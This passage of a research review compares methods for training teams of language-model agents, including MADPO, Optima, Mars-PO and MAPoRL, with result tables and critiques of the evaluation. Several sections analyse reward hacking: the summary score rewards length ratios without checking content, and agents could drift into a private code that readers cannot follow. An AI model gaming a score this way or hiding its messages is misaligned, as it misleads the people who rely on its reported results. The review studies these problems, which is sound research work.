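Two agents that write independently produce a given pair of texts with a probability equal to the product of their separate probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the joint margin adds up the two agents' log-ratios:

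$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MADPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_1(w) + \rho_2(w) - \rho_1(l) - \rho_2(l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the winning run, $l$ is the losing run, and $\rho_i$ is the log-ratio of the text that agent $i$ wrote in a given run. Each agent adjusts only its own probabilities, but the size of the adjustment depends on the joint margin.

This can slow one agent's learning when the other has already learned to favor the winning run. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose agent 1's log-ratio is already 20 higher for the winning run than for the losing run, while agent 2's log-ratios are equal. The margin is 2 and the predicted preference is 0.88, so both agents learn from this pair with a weight of 0.12. The weight would be 0.5 if agent 1 had learned nothing yet, so agent 2 learns from the pair about a quarter as fast, although its own text has not improved.

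A second difficulty arises when several divisions of labour work equally well. Suppose a request needs the weather in Paris and in Rome, and each agent looks up one city at random. Half of the runs cover both cities. In half of those, agent 1 takes Paris and agent 2 takes Rome, and in the rest they do the reverse. The winning runs therefore push each agent towards Paris as often as towards Rome, and the loss is lowest if neither agent changes. Yet the team would succeed every time if agent 1 always took Paris and agent 2 always took Rome.

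A coordinator could learn to produce both successful splits and never a collision, but two independent agents cannot, because neither knows which city the other has picked. Liu and colleagues derive the loss by assuming that the model can produce any distribution of joint runs, which independent agents cannot do. In practice, a chance imbalance in the pairs can start a convention, and fresh runs will then contain more winners that follow it. The function-call task resembles this example because the two agents receive nearly identical prompts, with no instruction about who should make which call.

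### Results against the same agents without training

The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. Summaries are measured by the share of the maximum score, code by the test pass rate, and function calls by the share of correct answers. Travel plans are measured by the share that meet all commonsense constraints, such as scheduling activities in the city where the traveller is that day.

| Two-agent team | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel plans |
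|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working in parallel | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| MADPO, working in parallel | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Untrained, second agent reads the first agent's work | 21.7 | 62.5 | 25.5 | 66.9 |
| Untrained, agents discuss | 22.3 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 62.5 |

MADPO improved the parallel team enormously on summaries and slightly on code and function calls, but made it much worse on travel plans. On a stricter travel measure, which also requires the plan to stay within the budget and meet the user's wishes, the success rate fell from 8.3% to zero.

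Different prompts probably do not explain these results. For code and summaries, the study takes its prompts from an earlier paper by the same laboratory, *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, trained and untrained coding agents received the same prompts when they worked in parallel. For function calls and travel plans, the newer study's appendix lists one prompt per agent and no separate version for the untrained team, which suggests that both teams received the same prompts, though the appendix does not say so.

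The small gains are uncertain because the tests are small. The code test has 16 problems, so a gain of 8.8 points is about one and a half problems. If each problem counted as passed or failed, a pass rate of 50% on 16 problems would have a standard error of 12.5 points. Repeating the runs five times does not reduce that error, since the problems stay the same. The function-call test has 40 requests, so a gain of 2.8 points is about one request. The travel test has only 22 trips, but the loss is more than five trips. The gain on summaries is 70 points on 250 posts, which is far too large to be due to chance.

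Letting the second agent read the first agent's work, with no training, gave better results than MADPO on every task except summaries. The second agent then has to wait for the first, which increased the response time for summaries from 2.1 to 4.3 seconds in the 2025 paper. More communication did not always help, since a round of discussion halved the code score. Liu and colleagues did not apply MADPO to either arrangement in which agents read each other's work, so their results do not show whether it would improve messages.

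Some of the trouble may come from DPO itself rather than from teamwork. When Liu and colleagues trained a single model of about the team's combined size with ordinary DPO, its score fell from 56.3 to 44.2 on code and from 71.3 to 59.8 on travel plans. The team also loses accuracy by splitting the work. Without training, the single model answered 47.5% of the function-call requests correctly, about three times the MADPO team's rate, although it made 2.4 calls per request while each MADPO agent made 1.1.

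### What the summary score measures

The largest gain depends on a score that never compares the summaries with the post. The scoring rule gives up to 3 points:

- 0.5 points if both summaries have at least 8 tokens.
- Up to 1.5 points if the detailed summary is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one and has more than twice as many different words. Ratios somewhat outside these limits earn part of the credit.
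- Up to 0.6 points for overlap between the two vocabularies, as a measure of consistent style.
- Up to 0.4 points for transition words such as "however" or "for example", as a measure of coherence.

A team could therefore earn a high score by submitting the same two paragraphs for every post, even if neither mentioned anything in the post. The short one might have 20 words and the long one 50, with more than twice as many different words, a few words in common and several kinds of transition.

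The 2025 paper uses the same kind of score and reports its parts separately. Its agents were also two Qwen3-1.7B models, but they were trained with reinforcement learning on the score itself. The total rose from 23.2 to 94.5, almost exactly the rise that MADPO produced later. The part for length and vocabulary ratios went from 25.9 to 98.7, and coherence from 56.5 to 78.5. Style consistency was high both before training (98.3) and after (97.1), because a vocabulary overlap of only 3% earns full marks. In this version, scoring stops if either ratio falls outside the permitted range, which is why the total could start so low despite near-perfect style consistency.

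These agents mainly learned to write summaries of suitable relative lengths. MADPO probably had the same effect, although Liu and colleagues do not break down its summary score. In Park and colleagues' single-agent experiments, models trained with DPO also readily learned to write longer answers, even though nobody wanted them, and the labels here reward relative length directly.

Hitting the right length ratio takes some coordination, because it depends on both texts and neither agent can see the other's. Each agent can do its part by always writing about the same amount. One agent is prompted for "a few sentences" and the other for a detailed summary, but neither is given the target ratio. An untrained team told to write about 30 and 75 words would be a useful baseline, but neither paper includes one. The second agent is also prompted to use transition words, which count toward the score.

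In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues call their metrics "simple approximations" of what a more complex reward model might assess, and they acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task better. The 70-point gain is good evidence that DPO can teach two agents to write in complementary forms, but it is not evidence that their summaries are more accurate or useful.

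The other tasks have measures that are harder to satisfy by form alone. Code is run against unit tests, function calls must match reference answers, and travel plans are checked for consistency. On these tasks MADPO produced two small gains and one large loss. The training labels still gave some credit for form. For code, the scoring rule awards 1.5 of its 4 points when the main function calls the helper and also does some work of its own. The share of solutions with a valid call rose from 18.4% to 28.5%, partly because of this bonus.

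### Stored and fresh pairs

To test offline training, Liu and colleagues collected 80 pairs in advance and trained on the 16 with the best winning runs. For the online version, they collected the same total in four rounds of 20 and added the best four pairs from each round to the training set. The default version, which produced the MADPO results above, also collected pairs in rounds but gave older pairs less weight.

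| MADPO training data | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained, parallel) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Stored pairs | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
| Fresh pairs, equal weight | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Fresh pairs, older ones weighted less | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

After training on stored pairs, the team scored lower than it did untrained on three of the four tasks. On code, training on fresh pairs from new runs raised the score by 35.5 points over training on stored pairs, a difference of more than five of the 16 problems. That difference is much larger than the gain over the untrained team, so collecting new runs matters more here than the decision to train.

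Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on code to a lack of good examples. The untrained coding model rarely cooperates, so few of its runs show an effective division of labour, and the team settled into having one agent do everything while the other stayed idle. Adding more stored pairs did not change this. The lack of examples explains why the agents failed to share work, but it does not obviously explain why the pass rate fell, since an agent working alone can still write code that passes the tests.

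The result fits the warning in the TeamTR analysis that stored runs become outdated as teammates change. In further tests, the agents' scores on code and function calls fell as they trained on pairs from earlier and earlier rounds. Scores on summaries, code and function calls also improved when the comparison runs came from a later version of the agents instead of the original model.

Travel planning was the exception, where the stored pairs gave the best of the three MADPO results. MADPO training tended to collapse partway through this task, so later rounds contained worse plans than earlier ones. A preference label only ranks two plans against each other, so the preferred plan can still be bad. Keeping only the highest-scoring pairs helps only if some of the plans are good. The format of the plans is unlikely to be the cause, because the software fixed the structure of every answer and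 the agents filled in only the values.

The labels may have contributed to the collapse. They come from a score that gives partial credit for complete fields, varied restaurants, consistent routes and contributions from both agents. A plan passes only if it satisfies every commonsense constraint, so one plan can beat another on partial credit while both fail. The winning plans may also have become less likely during training, which the DPO loss permits. Liu and colleagues do not test either explanation.

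### Larger models and coordinators as comparators

If a team's own runs contain few good examples, a stronger model could supply better ones. Liu and colleagues replaced the same-size comparator with models from the same family that were two and four times as large, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger outside model. In each case, two copies of the comparator worked separately, as the agents do. In another test, a coordinator that could see everything wrote both parts of the comparison runs.

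| Source of comparison runs for MADPO | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-size model | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Model twice as large | 61.3 | 49.2 | 3.8 | 43.2 |
| Model four times as large | 71.8 | 49.8 | 21.9 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.6 | 65.7 | 22.7 | 47.4 |
| Coordinator | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro outperformed the same-size comparator on three tasks. It gained 15.7 points over the untrained agents on code and 9.9 on function calls, equivalent to two or three code problems and four function-call requests. These gains are the best evidence in the study that MADPO can help a decentralised team. The travel score remained almost 19 points below the untrained team's.

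This improvement may come more from imitating the outside model than from learning from the team's own successes. The study does not report how often the outside model's run won, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Stronger comparators did not help consistently. Liu and colleagues suggest that small agents struggle to reproduce what a much larger model does. That is plausible for code but less so for summaries, where the same small agents reached 92.9 with a comparator of their own size. Scores on function calls were also erratic, at 3.8% with a comparator twice as large and 21.9% with one four times as large. A steadily widening gap in ability would not produce that pattern, though unstable training measured on a small test might.

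Training on the coordinator's runs gave the worst results for code, where the trained team passed only 16.5% of tests, compared with 50.0% before training. A coordinator writes the helper and the main function together, so the main function can rely on what the helper returns. Suppose the helper returns a list of prime numbers and the main function loops over that list. This works for the coordinator, but a separate agent that learns to write the same main function without seeing its partner's helper will produce an error whenever that helper returns "true" or "false" instead. Training agent A to write "Wednesday" when it has only the warehouse schedule, as described earlier, causes the same problem.

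The loss on code comes mainly from the coordinator's view of both parts, not its size. The coordinator was about twice as large as each agent, but two copies of a model that size, working separately, gave 49.2% on code. The other tasks do not show the same effect. On summaries and function calls, the coordinator was a better source of runs than the separate larger models, and on travel plans the difference was about half a trip. The harm from centralised examples may therefore be greatest when one agent's work has to fit the details of the other's.

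Training a coordinator on other coordinators' runs avoids this mismatch. A coordinator trained this way scored 87.4 on summaries, compared with 30.3 for an untrained single model of comparable size. The scores were 65.8 and 56.3 on code, 48.3 and 47.5 on function calls, and 73.6 and 71.3 on travel plans. Most of the improvement is again on summaries, and the gains on function calls and travel plans each amount to less than one test item.

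### A learned reward and the true reward

MARLHF trains its reward model on the same kind of preference pairs that MADPO uses. The agents then make four new attempts at each task, and the reward model scores them. Between rounds of data collection, MARLHF agents therefore get feedback on what they currently write, while MADPO agents train on a fixed set of pairs.

Liu and colleagues also trained teams with reinforcement learning, using the scoring rule itself as the reward. The 2025 paper introduced multi-agent GRPO (MAGRPO), which extends GRPO to teams. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced two methods that use critics, which are networks that estimate future reward. CoLLM-CC trains one critic shared by all the agents, and CoLLM-DC trains a separate critic for each agent.

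| Training of a decentralised team | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADPO, preference pairs | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| MARLHF, reward learned from pairs | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| MAGRPO, true reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| CoLLM-DC, true reward | 95.4 | 59.3 | 28.7 | 42.8 |
| CoLLM-CC, true reward | 95.2 | 75.2 | 53.4 | 84.3 |

MARLHF beat the untrained team on all four tasks, though its gain on travel plans amounts to only one trip. It beat MADPO by 29 points on travel plans, but its lead on code is too small to mean much. On the code task, MARLHF's graphics memory use peaked at about 180 GB, compared with about 75 GB for MADPO. MARLHF also depends on fresh data, since with stored pairs it scored below the untrained team on every task except summaries.

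Training on the true reward gave much better results when the agents had to do more than match lengths. MAGRPO outscored decentralised MADPO by 12.5 points on code, 28.2 on function calls and 34.7 on travel plans. The agents could therefore have coordinated better without messages than they did after MADPO training. But CoLLM-DC did almost as badly as MADPO on travel plans, so access to the true reward does not guarantee success.

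Liu and colleagues conclude that MAPL comes within 1% of MAGRPO's performance on summaries and travel plans. This holds for the best version of MAPL on each task. On travel plans, that version is MARLHF with an 8-billion-parameter coordinator, while the MAGRPO figure appears to be for two separate 4-billion-parameter agents. For decentralised DPO, the claim holds only on summaries.

A reinforcement-learning method that works well with true rewards can also fail with learned ones. When MARLHF used the shared critic of CoLLM-CC instead of MAGRPO, its travel score fell from 70.5 to 37.5, and with separate critics it fell to 14.6. A critic that learns from an inaccurate reward model adds its own errors to the model's. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026), from the same laboratory, continues the work on critics for agents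 with limited communication. Its method maintains beliefs about contextual information during training, and the paper reports better results than with plain actor-critic training, especially on tasks with several turns.

Adding a third agent did not make preference training more effective overall. On function calls, an untrained team of three scored 17.5, one trained with MADPO scored 15.1, and one trained with MARLHF scored 18.4. On travel plans, the scores were 63.1, 44.3 and 72.6, respectively. MARLHF therefore helped the larger team on travel plans but hardly at all on function calls.

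### Small tests, few pairs and error-free labels

These results come from agents with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. Liu and colleagues also trained teams in which one or both agents were larger. These teams scored higher on function calls and travel plans, both before and after training. They did worse on code in the configurations tested, and they gained less from training on summaries because they started from a higher score.

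The experiments also used very little preference data. Stored training used 16 pairs, and each round of fresh training added four. More stored pairs helped on summaries and function calls. On travel plans, they helped up to about 100 pairs, and the benefit faded beyond 120, perhaps because weaker examples diluted the few good ones. A larger collection of varied, successful runs could give better results.

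Liu and colleagues tuned how quickly older pairs lose weight and chose different values for MADPO and MARLHF. They list a training set and an evaluation set for each task but no third set for tuning, so the chosen values may partly fit the evaluation items and slightly inflate the method's results.

The labels differ most from ordinary use. The framework is meant for tasks without a reliable metric, but in these experiments a fixed scoring rule labelled every pair. The labels therefore contained no errors by that rule's standard. Liu and colleagues also used the scores to select the pairs with the highest-scoring winners, which a human annotator who can only say which of two runs is better could not do. They propose substituting a learned reward model or a simpler metric, but they do not test how well MADPO works with either, or how many wrong labels it can tolerate.

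## Experiments that train agents on the exchanges of successful runs

The MADPO agents never wrote to each other, so their results provide little evidence about training on messages. In *OPTIMA*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained agents that do write to each other and got the clearest positive result for this kind of training. The conference version, *OPTIMA* (2025), has the same main results.

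Two agents, both run on the same Llama 3 8B model, work on each task. Half of the tasks require the agents to exchange information. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, each question requires combining facts from several documents, and each agent receives only some of them. For example, the question may ask which of two films is newer when each agent knows the release date of only one. In TriviaQA and CBT (a test based on children's books), the passages go to the agents at random, so one agent may hold all the relevant information. The other half are debates in which one agent solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. These problems come from GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), ARC-C (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

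### How Optima finds its winners

Optima runs six rounds, and in each one the agents generate conversations, a formula ranks them, a filter selects the best, and the model trains on the selection. The untrained model writes in much the same style every time, so Chen and colleagues add a step before these rounds to vary it. On most tasks, they add a random instruction to use a particular format, such as a list or a table, and fine-tune the model on the best conversations with that instruction removed. Every version of Optima therefore begins with SFT, including the one that later uses DPO.

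The reward for a conversation has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{token}}\,\frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{most tokens used on this task}} + \lambda_{\text{loss}}\,\frac{1}{L_{\max}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the score for the final answer. The second term penalises length. The third measures readability using $L_{\max}$, the base model's loss on the least predictable message in the conversation. A low loss means the base model gives the text a high probability, so this term keeps the agents from inventing a private code.

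On the question-answering tasks, $\lambda_{\text{token}}$ is 0.6 and $\lambda_{\text{loss}}$ is 1. If the longest conversation about a question has 500 tokens, a correct but cryptic conversation of 50 tokens with a loss of 4 scores almost the same as a correct, plainer one of 250 tokens with a loss of 2. The first scores 1 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 1.19, and the second scores 1 − 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.20.

The SFT version trains on the best conversation for each task. The DPO version trains on pairs of messages taken from a tree of conversations, in which each node is a message. To build the tree, the search picks a message that has led to high rewards and differs from those it has already used, and the agents finish the conversation from there three times. Eight repetitions produce 24 conversations per task. Each message's score is the average reward of the branches that follow it. Two messages can form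 a pair if they reply to the same history and their scores differ by at least 0.2. On most tasks, the better message must also score at least 0.4. Training uses the half of the pairs whose better messages score highest.

In the delivery example, the search could try both the list of loading days and the cheerful greeting as agent A's opening message. B would reply to each. The same model wrote both messages for the same task, so the pair cannot reflect a difference between strong and weak teams, which was the problem in the worked example about polish. B's actual behaviour affects the score, and each round collects new pairs from the current agents.

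Two weaknesses remain. A message that the search never extends gets its score from a single branch, and a single branch succeeds half the time after the cheerful greeting. When it does, the two messages tie on the task, and only length and readability can separate them. The length penalty can also create a pair by itself. If two messages lead to equally good answers and equally readable conversations, but one conversation is shorter by a third of the longest one's length, their scores differ by 0.2. Some pairs therefore train agents only to be brief, although the developers chose to reward that surface feature deliberately.

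The DPO version also adds a term that directly raises the probability of the winning message, which counters plain DPO's tendency to let that probability fall. A third version alternates rounds of SFT with rounds of standard DPO.

### Where the trained agents improved

Chen and colleagues compare the trained agents with two untrained teams, one that debates in ordinary language and another, AutoForm, that is told to use concise formats. The table gives the score for each task, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

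| Task | Untrained, ordinary language | Untrained, concise formats | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.4 (571) | 28.2 (98) | 54.5 (68) | 52.5 (46) | 55.6 (63) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.9 (544) | 24.7 (118) | 72.4 (61) | 66.1 (36) | 74.2 (55) |
| TriviaQA | 71.0 (409) | 60.9 (74) | 71.9 (52) | 69.3 (69) | 77.1 (33) |
| CBT | 53.8 (493) | 35.0 (65) | 71.8 (39) | 66.7 (37) | 70.1 (39) |
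| MATH | 29.8 (1,518) | 26.1 (644) | 30.1 (830) | 30.4 (273) | 29.3 (488) |
| GSM8K | 72.5 (515) | 71.0 (411) | 79.5 (312) | 78.5 (270) | 80.4 (247) |
| ARC-C | 71.4 (478) | 60.2 (221) | 74.1 (92) | 74.5 (98) | 77.1 (88) |
| MMLU | 51.5 (517) | 43.8 (199) | 56.8 (124) | 59.6 (62) | 60.2 (57) |

The abstract's claim of a 2.8-fold gain with less than 10% of the tokens comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the score rose from 25.9 to 74.2 and token use fell to 10.1% of the ordinary-language team's. The paper's text gives the gain as 38.3%, but its table shows 48.3 points.

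Scores improved most on the two tasks where each agent lacks facts that the other has, and barely improved on MATH, where both agents see the whole problem. On MATH, the DPO version gained only 0.6 points of accuracy but used 18% of the tokens. A smaller base model, Llama 3.2 3B, shows the same pattern. Its best score on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 27.6 to 66.8, while its best scores on MATH and GSM8K rose by about one point or less.

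Most of the token saving does not require training. Telling the untrained agents to be concise cut their tokens on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 544 to 118 and lowered their score by only 1.2 points. The trained agents are also prompted to be extremely concise, so this team is the closer comparison. The trained agents use about half as many tokens as this team and score three times as high. On CBT and ARC-C, the instruction to be concise made the untrained team much less accurate, while training produced short messages without that loss.

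DPO alone was less accurate than SFT on all four information-exchange tasks, though it usually used fewer tokens. Alternating the two gave the highest score on six of the eight tasks, but never beat SFT by more than about five points. SFT on the best conversations therefore explains most of the improvement, while training on preference pairs adds a little accuracy and makes the conversations shorter.

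### How far to trust the largest gains

The question-answering tasks are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference has two words, a ten-word answer that contains both scores 0.33, and the two words alone score 1. Agents could therefore triple their score by learning to leave out the extra words. In *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), three agents trained on HotpotQA did come to give very short final answers. Shorter answers probably do not explain all of Optima's gain, since the untrained team with concise formats also scored low. But a conversation ends early only when both agents mark the same answer in the required way, and learning to do this may account for some of the improvement. The debates on GSM8K, ARC-C and MMLU avoid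 the F1 problem because they are scored on exact answers, and the best gains there were 6 to 9 points.

The trained teams' advantage also shrinks when the comparison accounts for the number of tokens used. A single untrained agent that answers eight times and takes a majority vote scores 35.7 on MATH, well above any trained team that answers once. When Chen and colleagues let the trained teams vote too, with a similar number of tokens, the best team scored 36.9. On GSM8K, the single agent scored 80.3 and the best team 84.4. On MMLU, they scored 54.0 and 61.2.

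Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the reward by removing them one at a time. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the SFT version scored the same without the length penalty but used almost five times as many tokens. Without the penalty, the DPO version scored 6.8 points higher and the alternating version 10.7 points lower. On ARC-C, accuracy changed by at most one point, while token use rose by a factor of 2.7 to 6.3. The length penalty therefore mainly improves efficiency, and its effect on accuracy is unpredictable.

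Removing the readability part of the reward lowered the scores of all three versions on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 2.7 to 7.5 points. In the paper's example of the question about two films, agents trained with the full reward each sent the title and date of the film they knew about, and then both answered. Without the readability part, the first agent sent only "1968" and its answer, before hearing the other film's date. 1968 was early enough to make this a good guess, and the answer was correct, so labeling by outcome would have marked the message as good. In an example from ARC-C, the solver's reasoning became so brief that the critic accepted a wrong answer, whereas the agents trained with the full reward found the error.

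Because one model plays both agents, training changes both the writer and the reader. The scores cannot show whether the messages became more informative or the model became better at using them. *From Agents to Edges* (2026), which also studies communication on HotpotQA, suggests that both matter. Its method, which adjusts the sending agent, the receiving agent and a convention they share, scored 2.06 and 3.11 points higher than versions that adjusted only one of the two agents.

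That study uses a different method, so it does not replicate Optima, and no independent team appears to have published a replication. Chen and colleagues repeated their own experiment with three agents. Their best score on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 62.0, compared with 22.6 for an untrained team using concise formats. The score of 62.0 is lower than with two agents, presumably because each agent held fewer of the facts.

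### Learning from teammates' solutions

Agents that debate mathematics problems can improve their results by getting better at solving the problems individually, without communicating any differently. *Mars-PO* (Lou, Wang and An, 2024) shows how preference training can produce such a gain, because its agents exchange no messages. The three agents are Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 3.1, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each that had already been trained to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems.

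Each model writes 30 or 40 solutions to every training problem. A separate reward model scores the correct solutions from all three, and the highest-scoring ones become a shared set of winners. The losers come from each model's own wrong solutions, so Llama learns to prefer its teammates' best solutions to its own mistakes. The loss combines DPO with a term that directly raises the winner's probability, as in Optima. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems that each model solved alone after training.

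| Training | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| SFT on the shared winners | 83.2 | 51.9 | 50.8 |
| Plain DPO on the model's own solutions | 72.2 | 51.4 | 42.5 |
| Mars-PO, one round | 83.5 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| Mars-PO, three rounds | 83.7 | 54.1 | 57.8 |

The weakest model gained the most, and Qwen, the strongest, hardly changed. Its improvement of 0.2 points on GSM8K amounts to about three of the 1,319 test problems. One would expect this pattern if Llama and DeepSeek were learning mathematics from Qwen. Qwen's developers also made the reward model that chose the winners, which could favour Qwen's solutions further. Training did not make the three models more useful as a team, because asking Qwen alone was the best option both before and after.

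Mars-PO still provides evidence about which pairs to use. After one round, contrasting the shared winners with Llama's own errors added 5.1 points, while SFT on the winners alone added 0.5. Plain DPO on each model's own solutions lowered every score in the table. Lou and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the models had already trained heavily on similar problems. Many of the Mars-PO pairs compare one model's writing with another's, which made polish look useful in the worked example. Accuracy still rose, so a stylistic shortcut in the pairs does not rule out real learning.

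### When imitating good debates made agents worse

Optima's SFT results suggest that agents can learn to collaborate by copying successful conversations. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *MAPoRL2*. Their agents run on Phi-3-mini, an instruction-tuned model with 3.4 billion parameters. Each agent first answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over two more turns. A majority vote decides the final answer.

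The researchers collected 12,800 debates between untrained agents on GSM8K-style problems and discarded those with badly formatted answers or a wrong final vote. From the rest, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,280 debates with the highest scores from a verifier, a network that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. Accuracy after the second turn fell from 68.9% to 57.8%, and after the third from 63.9% to 52.5%. The decline persisted when they varied the randomness of the model's sampling.

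The debates may have contained little collaboration for the agents to copy. In the second turn of debates between untrained agents, 58.6% of answers stayed right, 10.2% changed from wrong to right, and 9.1% changed from right to wrong. So in the highest-scoring debates, the agents probably had the right answer from the start and just agreed. That would explain why the agents learned nothing about correcting each other, but not why they became worse.

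Optima's SFT version raised the GSM8K score by 7 points on the same kind of data, so this training does not always fail. Optima keeps the best of several conversations about each problem, which can include difficult problems that the agents solve only occasionally, whereas selecting the top tenth of all debates probably favours easy ones. Optima also repeats the process with new conversations. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) reports improvements over untrained debate after one round of fine-tuning on 500 examples, without using the correct answers. Park, Han and colleagues attribute such successes to the extra techniques that other researchers used to create better examples. They tested only SFT, so their results do not show how DPO would have performed on the same debates.

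Their alternative, MAPoRL, trains the agents together by reinforcement learning. The verifier scores every answer, and an agent's reward for an answer also includes all the agents' later scores, since the answer may have influenced them. With two turns and no discounting, the reward is the average of the answer's own score and the team's mean score in the next turn. A wrong answer that scores 0.2 but helps the team reach 0.9 earns 0.55, while a better answer that scores 0.6 but leaves the team at 0.4 earns 0.5. The reward can favour an answer for its effect on partners, but it does not account for what the partners would have done without that answer.

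After this training, the agents' accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68% in the first turn of debate to 80% in the second and 81% in the third. Untrained agents scored 68%, 69% and 64%. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the trained agents reached 53% in the third turn and the untrained agents 47%.

MAPoRL also has a control that Mars-PO lacks. When the trained models answered questions without seeing a discussion, they scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K, and the untrained model scored 60.9%. Training had not made them better at solving problems alone, so the gain came from how they used the discussion.

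Most of that gain seems to come from reading messages rather than writing them. In this experiment, training covered only the second and third turns, so the first-turn answers came from the same untrained model in both cases. The trained agents' accuracy rose by 12 points in the second turn, when they had only those first-turn answers to read. It rose by only 1.2 points in the third turn, when they first read each other's writing. Some of the second-turn gain may not depend on a partner, because an agent can also improve by checking its own earlier answer. A test with one agent revising alone would measure how much of the gain comes from this self-checking.

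Park, Han and colleagues argue that the agents must train together because an agent that trains with a fixed partner adapts to that partner's faults. They illustrate this with a simple game that rewards cooperation only after enough contributions, and in which contributing lowers an agent's payoff until then. An agent trained with a fixed partner that contributed 50–70% of the time tended to avoid contributing, while two agents trained together contributed much more. The result depends on the payoffs they chose, but the same risk applies to any method that collects successful messages from a partner that never changes.

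### Talking cars that review their failures

The debates that Phi-3 imitated included no agreement on how to work together. In *CoopReflect* (called LLM+Debrief in an earlier version), Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) first had agents agree on a way of working together, then trained a small model to copy them.

Their agents drive simulated cars and send each other messages in English every half second. In three of the six scenarios, one vehicle can see a danger that another cannot. For example, a car is trying to overtake a stopped truck, and only the truck has a clear view of the oncoming lane. In the other three, the drivers have to settle who goes first. The agents use GPT-4o-mini while driving. When poor cooperation causes a crash or a standstill, they use the stronger GPT-4o for a discussion in which one agent proposes a joint strategy and the others revise it. Each agent then writes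 a summary, which becomes part of its instructions for later drives. Learning lasts for up to 60 drives per scenario and does not change the model's weights.

Cui and colleagues then used SFT to train DistilGPT2, a very small language model from 2019, on the messages and driving commands from the successful drives. A large model served as the teacher. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their goal in time without a crash. The teacher column comes from a second evaluation of joint review, which apparently used the best strategies from several learning runs.

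| Scenario | Untrained, silent | Untrained, with messages | Each agent reflects alone, with messages | Joint review | Teacher | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, blocked view | 0.0 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 83.3 |
| Red light | 6.7 | 38.9 | 47.8 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 91.1 |
| Left turn | 6.7 | 14.4 | 47.8 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 96.7 |
| Overtaking, negotiated | 7.2 | 11.7 | 43.3 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
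| Highway merge | 0.0 | 32.8 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Highway exit | 66.1 | 46.7 | 45.6 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 96.7 |

Joint review did better than individual reflection in every scenario. In the written strategy for the overtaking scenario, the truck watches the oncoming lane and warns the car, and the car waits until its own sensors agree with the truck's report. The agents had trouble with one another's long, natural-sounding messages, and in some scenarios they came to rely on short signals such as "hold" and "go". An agreed response to each signal matters as much as the signal, because some untrained agents sent sensible messages that their partners did not act on.

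The messages themselves helped most clearly when one driver could not see the danger. In those scenarios, no silent method succeeded in more than 36% of cases. When the drivers only had to agree on an order, messages sometimes made results worse. Untrained agents handled the highway exit better in silence, and silent agents that reflected alone succeeded in 84.4% of cases on the highway merge. Cui and colleagues did not test joint review without messages during the drive. Some of its success in the negotiation scenarios may therefore come from a rule the agents agreed on in advance, such as which car yields, and they might have followed that rule just as well without talking.

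The way strategies were selected also makes the method look slightly better than it is. A learning run could restart up to three times if it had not produced 20 successful drives in a row, which gave it several chances to find a good strategy. The other learning methods were allowed the same restarts, but the untrained agents did not use them.

The small model nearly matched its teacher in these scenarios, with an average success rate of 92.8% compared with 93.6%. It also handled all six scenarios with one set of weights and took under half a second per decision, while the large model took about ten seconds. Imitation worked far better here than in the Phi-3 debates, perhaps because the successful drives all followed an explicit convention that the small model could copy.

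Copying the convention did not teach the small model when to apply it. Cui and colleagues also tested safe versions of the scenarios, with no risk of collision. In the safe version of overtaking with a blocked view, the untrained agents succeeded every time, the agents with joint review succeeded in 98.9% of cases, and the small model succeeded in 14.4%. The small model never crashed, so it must have waited until time ran out in the remaining cases.

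## Experiments that score a message by whether the partner understood it

Agents can succeed at driving or debating for reasons unrelated to any one message. A reference game rules out most of those reasons. A speaker and a listener see the same few pictures, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes the target, and the listener picks a picture. With four pictures and no description, the listener would be right 25% of the time, so accuracy above that level measures how much the messages help.

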